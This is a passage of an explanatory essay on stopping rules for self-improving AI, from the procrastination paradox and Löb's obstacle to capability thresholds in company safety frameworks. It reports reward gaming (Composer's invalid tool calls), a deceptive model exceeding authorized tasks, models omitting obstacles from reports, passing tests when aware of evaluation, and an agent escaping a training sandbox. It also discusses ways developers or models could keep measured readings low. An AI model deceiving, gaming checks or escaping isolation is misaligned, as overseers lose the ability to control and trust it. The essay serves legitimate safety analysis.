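We can apply the example to stopping rules by treating the button as a stop command. Suppose people tell a self-improving system to halt for an inspection at a time of its choosing. Another round of improvement is always worth a little, so each version would rather wait, as long as the inspection will still happen. Each version concludes that it will, because the next version can halt for it. As a result, the inspection never happens, even though no version objects to it.

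The argument fails if the command has a deadline, or if some successor is in a different position and has to act. It also fails if a version does not fully trust its successor's proofs, and whether it can is a question of logic.

### A default action and a checked proof

Fallenstein and Soares study an agent with two parts. A fallback policy supplies a default action for every situation. A suggester, which may be clever but unreliable, can propose a different action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof mechanically and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, or the default if it isn't. As long as the axioms behind the proofs are true, the agent does at least as well as its default, however bad the suggester is.

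In the button problem, the default is to press and the suggestion is to wait. For a stopping rule, the default would be to stop, and the system would need a proof to continue.

Suppose the suggester proposes a rewrite that creates a successor of the same design. The agent can't work out what the successor will do, because that depends on proofs the successor hasn't found yet. The agent can only argue in general terms that the successor will keep to its default unless it proves that departing from it is at least as good, and that whatever the successor proves is true. But if the successor uses the same axioms as the agent, this argument assumes that the agent's own axioms never prove anything false, and the agent would have to prove that from those same axioms.

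### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that covers ordinary arithmetic. Write $\Box C$ for "$T$ proves $C$". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if $T$ proves $\Box C \to C$ ("if $T$ proves $C$, then $C$ is true"), then $T$ already proves $C$. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box C \to C$.
2. Construct a sentence $\Psi$ that means "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $C$". In symbols, $\Psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\Psi \to C)$.
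3. If $T$ proves $\Psi$, it also proves that it does so, because checking a proof is mechanical. From these two results it can derive $C$. $T$ can carry out this argument itself, so it proves $\Box\Psi \to \Box C$.
4. Together with step 1, this means that $T$ proves $\Box\Psi \to C$.
5. But $\Box\Psi \to C$ is what $\Psi$ means, so $T$ proves $\Psi$, and therefore also $\Box\Psi$.
6. From steps 4 and 5, $T$ proves $C$.

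*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) uses the same kind of sentence to show that programs able to find proofs about each other can verify that they will cooperate.

If an agent trusts all its own proofs, the theorem implies that its theory proves every statement $C$. If $C$ is "0 = 1", the theory proves a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in another form. If $C$ is "this action is at least as good as the default", the theory proves it for every action, so an agent whose default is to stop could justify doing anything else instead.

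The usual axioms of set theory (ZFC) do not include this self-trust. An agent that uses them can't complete step 3 of its reasoning about the button. It can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses by default. The same gap prevents it from approving even an obviously harmless rewrite of itself, a problem that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares regard the obstacle as what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and warn that overcoming the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

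The obstacle leads to a press only because pressing is the default. A Gödel machine keeps running its present program by default, so without a proof it doesn't stop. For logical caution to favour a stopping rule, stopping has to be the action that needs no proof.

The difficulty also arises outside set theory. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can refer to their own beliefs. Most models of agents in game theory and computer science are based on these logics. The paper offers two alternatives that avoid the inconsistency.

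### Trust that runs out

One way around the obstacle is to let each version trust a slightly weaker theory than its own. Let $T_0$ be ZFC. $T_1$ is $T_0$ plus axioms stating that everything $T_0$ proves is true, $T_2$ extends $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$. After seven rewrites the agent has reached $T_0$ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

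Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because they want an agent that can go on improving, but it gives a stopping rule a built-in limit. In the button problem, the agent can wait at most seven times, and then the version with $T_0$ must press the button. Unlike a step counter, this limit depends on what the agent can prove, so there is no number in memory to reset.

The limit still needs protection, because a system that could give itself new axioms could start again from level seven. People also have to choose the starting level. The limit covers only rewrites that need this kind of trust. An agent at level zero might still directly prove that a very simple successor, such as one that always takes the default action, is safe.

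### Trust without end

Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showed that if each theory in an endless chain proves that everything the next one proves is true, then every theory in the chain must prove something false about ordinary numbers. The button example shows why. If each agent in an endless line uses the corresponding theory, each can prove that a later agent will press the button. They therefore all wait, nobody presses it, and what they proved is false.

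The theories can be consistent, so the error is hard to detect from within them. Their theorems can all be true of a number system that contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. In that system, an agent presses the button at a step numbered by one of these extras, which no real agent would ever reach.

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the problem by itself. Researchers have restated it for reflective oracles, idealized machines that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose each agent must press the button if the oracle gives less than a 100% chance that a later agent will press it, and may otherwise choose whether to press. If the oracle gave one agent a chance below 100%, that agent would press, so the oracle would have to give the previous agent 100%. Applying this to the whole line leaves 100% as the only consistent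 answer at every step. But then no agent has to press, and the oracle remains consistent even if none does.

Christiano made a related attempt. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes a system that can know its own probabilities to within any margin, but never exactly. Given the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%", the system assigns it a probability of almost exactly 30% and remains unsure whether that probability is above or below 30%. This uncertainty avoids the contradiction that knowing the exact probability would cause. But Fallenstein and Soares report that the system is vulnerable to almost the same form of the procrastination paradox as agents that rely on proofs.

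### Which stopping rules a successor can inherit

Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, found an endless chain of theories that prove only true things, at the cost of weaker trust. Each theory $T_n$ consists of the usual axioms of arithmetic and one extra axiom:

> If $n$ is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then $T_{n+1}$ is consistent.

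For any particular $n$, a program can check the "if" part. If ZFC is consistent, the check always succeeds, so $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ never contradicts itself. The arithmetic axioms can't prove that the check succeeds for all $n$ at once, which is why Löb's theorem doesn't rule out the chain.

The chain is called descending in the title because each theory proves something the next one cannot. But the theories are numbered upward, so the agent never runs out of levels. By a standard measure of logical strength, the theories also stop getting weaker after finitely many steps.

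Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent is enough to trust it on statements of the form "for every time $t$, nothing bad happens up to $t$". If such a statement is false, something bad happens at a particular time. The successor's theory could then prove this by calculating events up to that time. If it also proved the original statement, it would contradict itself. (The argument assumes that a program could, in principle, calculate what happens.)

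The argument breaks down for "the system will stop at some time". If this is false, the system runs forever, and no finite calculation reveals it. A theory can prove the false statement and never run into a contradiction. Applied to stopping rules, the distinction looks like this:

| Requirement | What would show that it is false | Can each version trust the next on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system never passes 50,000 unvalidated changes | One moment with 50,001 | Yes |
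| It stops within ten steps of a reading above the threshold | One such reading followed by an eleventh step | Yes |
| It stops by step 1,000 | A system still running at step 1,001 | Yes |
| It will stop eventually | Nothing that happens in a finite time | No |
| It will stop eventually after any alarm | Nothing that happens in a finite time | No |

A deadline therefore turns a requirement that successors can't reliably pass on into one that they can. The table concerns readings and steps, which a program can calculate, so it doesn't help with "the system never becomes dangerous" unless someone can define danger as precisely.

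### Deadlines and discounts

Some critics see the paradox as a simple recursion error. Each agent's conclusion depends on the next agent's, and the chain never reaches an agent that presses the button. If the chain is finite, the last agent can't pass the task on, so it presses the button, and the earlier agents were right to rely on it. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* likewise treats the logical problem as fairly well understood for finite chains.

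The critics add that no real machine has an infinite future, and that many otherwise good methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems. Defenders answer that a person sees at once that someone must press the button now, even in the infinite case. A formal theory that does not reach this conclusion has not captured how people reason, which is a reason to be cautious about using it elsewhere.

The critics are right that a deadline removes the paradox, but a deadline alone does little for safety. If a system has a million steps before its deadline, the first 999,999 versions can all correctly conclude that a later one will stop. The system then stops at the last step, perhaps long after people needed it to. The deadline therefore has to reflect how long people can safely wait. The system must also be unable to change it, because a version that can extend the deadline by one step can reason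 just like the agent with the button.

Fallenstein and Soares consider discounting, where later outcomes count for less. Suppose each step counts for 90% as much as the one before and can bring a utility of at most 1. Everything after the first 50 steps then adds up to only about 0.05. Comparing two plans then requires only a series of statements about finite stretches of time, which the endless chain of theories can handle. The button problem also becomes easy. Pressing now is worth 1 and pressing at the next step is worth 0.9, so the agent presses now.

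Discounting the future works only if the discount outweighs the benefit of waiting. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent with a store of utility that doubles at every step, for a fixed maintenance fee. The agent can use up the store at any time, but if it expects to live forever, it always waits, so it pays fees forever and gets nothing. This problem arises without any self-trusting proofs. To make the agent act, a discount would have to cut the value of the future by more than half at every step. A self-improving system whose abilities grow quickly would need a similarly steep discount before it preferred stopping now to stopping later.

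### Trust from experience

Christiano doubts that safe self-improvement needs a special theory of trust. In his essay on Arbital, he imagines an agent that shares our values and estimates quantities as well as people do. How much good a successor would do is one more quantity for it to estimate. If the agent's beliefs are well calibrated, it won't predictably overrate or underrate the successor, and it will strike the right balance between reliability and efficiency.

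He points out that people have no axiom stating that their own reasoning is correct. They trust their judgement because of its record, and treat it much as they would a wise colleague's, as evidence that new facts can overturn. If he learns both that he gives a statement a probability of 49% and that it is true, he starts to believe it.

An agent that learns from the record of earlier versions would probably not wait forever for a later version to press the button. If 100 versions in a row have left it unpressed, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of estimating chances from a record, gives the next version only a 1 in 102 chance of pressing it. An agent that relies on proofs alone ignores this record.

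Christiano's argument assumes an agent that shares our values and has calibrated beliefs, but people want a stopping rule largely because they can't confirm that an agent has either. He replies that people could leave the remaining work on reliability to an AI with human-level judgement, since it would do that work as well as they would. To do that, they would still have to trust the AI.

The argument also depends on the number of rewrites. For a 99% chance that ten rewrites all go right, each must be about 99.9% reliable. At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, or about 1,750 a year, each update would need to be about 99.9994% reliable to have the same chance over a year. Christiano, who expects few important changes, suggests installing them in batches. By his estimate, a system that waits until its pending changes add up to a 30% productivity gain loses less than a quarter of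 its speed. Batches would also give people time to recheck a stopping rule before each installation.

### Later work on tiling agents

An agent "tiles" if it accepts successors that share its key properties and that accept their own successors in turn, like identical tiles across a floor. One early attempt to build one used model polymorphism, which requires a proof that an action is safe for some number of further steps, without fixing the number. Creighton (2019) interviewed Ramana Kumar of DeepMind for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*. Kumar's team tried to implement model polymorphism in a toy world and check every detail by computer. They built much of the machinery but did not complete the main proof.

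James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) uses a simpler trick on a small problem. A program must accept chocolate whenever someone offers it. The program may also accept other programs as successors, but every later program must accept chocolate too. If it accepts only successors that it can prove will follow this rule forever, Löb's theorem prevents it from accepting a copy of itself. Payor instead has the program prove that a successor is good, meaning that the successor accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that it can prove are good. The program knows that it will require this proof for every successor, so it can accept a copy of itself.

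If we replace "accepts chocolate" with "obeys a stop command", each version has to prove, before handing over control, that its successor obeys. No version has to prove in advance that all later versions will obey. But the proofs guarantee obedience only if they are right, and the program still can't establish that for itself. Payor calls the method brittle. It rejects some successors that seem harmless, such as one that accepts a program after proving only that a proof of the program's goodness exists.

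*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximize expected utility instead of searching for proofs. In the paper, one version of an agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify that other version when given the chance. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. The simplest theorem shows that an agent that chooses its responses to all situations at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. But such an agent has nothing left to decide later, so we learn little about trust from this result.

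A more realistic theorem covers an agent that decides each case as it comes, without knowing its later decisions. The theorem requires strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one response and can't force further modifications. The agent must also know how valuable its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They expect some limits on self-modification will always remain, because an agent can't learn from experience about a permanent change whose full consequences never arrive.

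*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption that the agent knows the value of its later choices. It allows errors that shrink as the agent learns, and shows that the agent's preference for modifying itself never exceeds the sum of these errors. Under further conditions, the average error over time falls to zero. A falling average is a weak safety guarantee. An agent that makes a serious error at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 11 in its first 1,024 steps, and its average error keeps falling, but a bad rewrite at any of those steps could permanently remove a stopping rule.

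Even a perfect tiling theorem would only guarantee that an agent's successors keep its goal. If that goal gives no weight to being stopped, the successors will give it no weight either.

Two recent proposals offer narrower guarantees. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), would require a proof for every self-modification, so that people can still establish properties of a system that rewrites itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes approximate trust over a limited number of steps instead of full certification of successors. A certificate of this limited kind expires after those steps, and if the system then stops by default, someone has to renew the certificate before the system can continue.

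## Limits on AI development tied to measured capability

AI companies measure each new model, compare the results with limits they chose themselves, and decide whether to go on, without waiting for proofs about a successor. These limits are stopping rules for a process that increasingly modifies itself, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development.

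People still choose what to train and when. But a model that writes training code may also write the test code or test questions, or summarize results for the people who decide. One new release can then change both the system $S$ and the pipeline $P$ that measures it.

### A limit on prediction error

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as a way to keep people in control while AI continues to improve. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it has enough safeguards. The first limit should depend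 on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose a numerical limit, an inspector or a penalty.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of $p_i$, its loss on that token is $-\ln p_i$. Perplexity over $N$ tokens is

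$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

An average loss of 2.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) gives a perplexity of about 7.4, and a loss of 1.8 gives about 6.0. A model with a perplexity of 6 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so this rule would take effect when perplexity falls below the limit.

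The idea of tying limits on AI development to measured capability came from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data, and that companies should therefore track the predictor. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of his figures for average loss, also called log-perplexity, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

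Loss has some advantages over an ordinary benchmark. It changes gradually, and models have not reached its floor. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. A model also has less opportunity to behave strategically when people score the probabilities it assigns to a fixed text than when it acts as an agent in a test.

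*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) examines OpenAI's results for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so a limit that seemed distant when people agreed on it could soon be close.

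The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Because the sample was fixed, the 13 results are comparable, but if the company replaced it with recent code, models would have written much of the new sample. A model may predict text by similar models more easily than text by people, so its loss could fall without any gain in ability. The error would at least be on the side of caution, because it would bring the limit closer.

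Comparing companies is harder because, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, the score depends on the training data and on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 90 nats on a page. If one tokenizer divides the page into 100 tokens and the other into 90, the average losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00, although both models predicted the page equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the choice of text would still matter. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement.

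*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, does not always favour the more accurate model. For example, two models might answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 90% on nine questions and 0.1% on the tenth. The second gives it 60% on eight and 40% on two. The first model gets nine right and the second gets eight, but the first model's one confident mistake raises its perplexity to 2.2, compared with 1.8 for the second.

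The hardest part may be choosing where to set the limit. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can now match past losses with past abilities, but setting a limit for future models requires guessing the loss at which the next dangerous ability will appear.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data release and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, so it does not measure what the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, such as how to solve science problems or write code.

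Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures behind this objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

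A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, though their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. If so, a loss below the limit suggests that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but a loss above the limit doesn't rule that level out.

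His second objection is that a company could easily avoid the limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes his argument that changes to training can make the loss worse without making the model weaker. Suppose a model often has to choose between two tokens, assigns 90% probability to its top choice, and is right 90% of the time. Its average loss is 0.33. If its developer flattens the probabilities to 75% and 25%, the model still ranks the same token first and is still right 90% of the time, but its loss rises to 0.40. An inspector could detect and reverse this change, but one hidden in the training data or method would be harder to find.

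Kaplan's third objection is that the limit would give companies a reason to start from smaller pretrained models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In a small example of the same danger, Cursor's Composer learned to make invalid tool calls to avoid a penalty. A limit could therefore increase the risk it is meant to reduce while its metric stays the same, a form of Goodhart's law. Lorica also reports Kaplan's point that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, so progress might jump as soon as the limit loosened.

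These objections apply most strongly to a rule that uses loss alone, but by Kaplan's own account, OpenAI's Pachocki suggested limits based on loss "and other measurements". A limit on loss can be useful as one of several triggers, any of which stops the process. It would cause some needless stops, and it would help little if the same training method also made the other measurements misleading.

Don't Worry About the Vase complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. According to Faisal, Kaplan has now offered one with three parts: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors working inside each company would check the results.

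The capability score covers reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't always recalculate it, and it depends on which tests are chosen. Online notes titled *Epoch AI* describe Anthropic's index as a combination of hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with scores that are not directly comparable to the public ones. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce those scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. On these three, models that reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models.

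The fourth measure, which tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions, but it had too little early data to be sure. A rule that halts development when progress accelerates might have required a halt under any of the other three measures but not under this one, for the same models over the same period.

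### Compute, task length and research speed

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is an older measure. Inspectors can count the physical computers that do the work, and a model cannot lower the count by behaving differently in a test. But better methods achieve more with the same amount of compute. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations today would need about $1.7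 \times 10^{25}$ a year later. A system that improves its own training methods could achieve that reduction sooner.

Another approach limits how much compute a company may spend on making models more capable, which requires deciding which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still slows progress if companies rename or rearrange their work to escape it. They also want reasonable experts to agree on how to apply it. Counting everything a company does would meet both conditions, but would leave no compute for safety research or outside access. They therefore propose some exceptions, although each one gives companies a reason to describe their work as exempt. Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work by mistake than overlook work that speeds up progress.

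METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A time horizon is easier to relate to a danger than a loss of 0.76 is, because people can imagine what a system might do in a day or a month of skilled work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025.

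Tests must get harder as fast as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. Such tasks can't distinguish a horizon of 30 hours from one of 300, because a model with either would complete nearly all of them, so a limit set at 100 hours would never be triggered. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. With tasks of 160 hours, about a working month, it takes 16,000. If the present pace continues, models' horizons will grow from 27 hours to 160 in about nine months. Kinniment and colleagues also found that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Their horizon tasks have answers that a program can check, but much real research does not.

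The measure closest to self-improvement is how much AI speeds up AI research. It still applies when training methods change, because it doesn't depend on how the speedup is achieved. But nobody can observe how quickly the same company would have progressed without AI. If a company does two years' work in one year, the reason might also be more chips or more staff.

The companies also hold most of the evidence. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could share its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained uncertain about it. The assessment came closer to an external audit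 than a company's own report does, but outsiders could not retrace its reasoning.

In the table below, a low reading is one that makes AI look less capable or its progress look slower. For perplexity, a low reading is a high number.

| Yardstick | Does it keep its meaning when methods change? | Who controls the measurement? | How could a developer keep the reading low? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No, because efficient methods do more with less | The developer, though inspectors can count chips | Classify some of the work as something else |
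| Perplexity | Partly, but it omits reinforcement learning | The developer, unless others supply the text and run the test | Flatten probabilities or move effort to later training |
| Time horizon | Largely, as long as there are harder tasks | METR for public models, the developer for others | Test an early version or allow fewer tools |
| Speed of research | Largely, but the comparison is a guess | The developer, which holds the records | Attribute progress to people or hardware |

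In each case, the developer benefits from a low reading because it can then continue. Companies also have a reason to want high readings, since they like to advertise capable models, but that reason is weaker for a model used only internally. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the last scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A rule that applies only at release would not cover the period when such a model helps build its successor.

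Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a rule for that period. As Faisal describes it, after training a new model that advances the frontier, companies would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Like Yudkowsky's improvements counter, this gives people time to catch up, and a model cannot manipulate a delay measured in days. People would still need a measure to decide which models advance the frontier.

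### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Many companies have written their own stopping rules into safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these frameworks as guidelines in which developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, pointed out that such commitments rely on accurate evaluations.

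OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two thresholds for self-improvement. At the "High" level, a model helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024, and OpenAI had to strengthen security. The "Critical" level covered a superhuman research agent, or AI that produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. At that level, OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group made recommendations, the company's leaders decided, and a committee of the board oversaw them. The framework let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

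The second test for "Critical" can only be met late, because the faster pace must last for several months. OpenAI's example of that pace is one model generation every four weeks. If "several months" means three, the company would go through about three generations before it had the evidence to stop. The superhuman research agent criterion was meant to give an earlier warning, but applying it requires a test of research ability that people can still grade.

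Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set one threshold for AI that had already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and another for AI that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Crossing either called for a review of the safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. Google's own governance bodies were responsible for such decisions. The 2025 revision extended the reviews to cover large internal deployments as well as public releases, which matters because a model can speed up research without being released.

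As of May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set its first research threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A higher threshold was the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. Once a model reached a threshold, Anthropic needed stronger security and a written case that it had identified and reduced the risks from misaligned goals. The chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy made the decision. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready, so detecting that a model had crossed a threshold no longer guaranteed a stop. The company moved towards published safety goals and regular risk reports.

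All three frameworks left the decision to the company whose model was being tested. They also measured ability against a human job or a past rate of progress, and both comparisons get harder as AI does more of the work. A company that uses models to write most of its code no longer has a recent record of how fast its engineers work without them.

### A model that failed its tests

Safety tests have stopped at least one major release. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports"). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within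 authorized tasks.

In the terms used for self-modifying systems, this was an acceptance gate. OpenAI rejected one candidate but kept developing others, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The case shows that the rule was not purely decorative, since the tests could return a bad result on a leading model and the company was willing to act on it at a commercial cost.

The refusal is much weaker evidence about the models that pass. Suppose that one set of tests catches 90% of misaligned models and another catches 30%. Either could have caught GPT-6.1 Astra, but the first was three times as likely to, so the refusal is some evidence that OpenAI's tests are good. To estimate how many misaligned models the tests miss, people need cases in which a model passed and later behaved badly, or models that researchers have deliberately given hidden faults. A model that recognizes that it is being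 evaluated may also pass tests that would otherwise have caught it.

Each new version also gives a misaligned model another chance to pass the tests by luck. But developers fix the faults that the tests reveal, so a later version may really be safer. To tell a repaired model from one that has adapted to the tests, OpenAI would need new tests that played no part in the repairs. Its announcement "Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol" (November 2026) reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work.

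Constantin reports that OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models that September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. This pause applied to development itself rather than to a release, and an incident prompted it. An escape is harder to misread than a score, but people learn of it only if they notice it, after the isolation has already failed.
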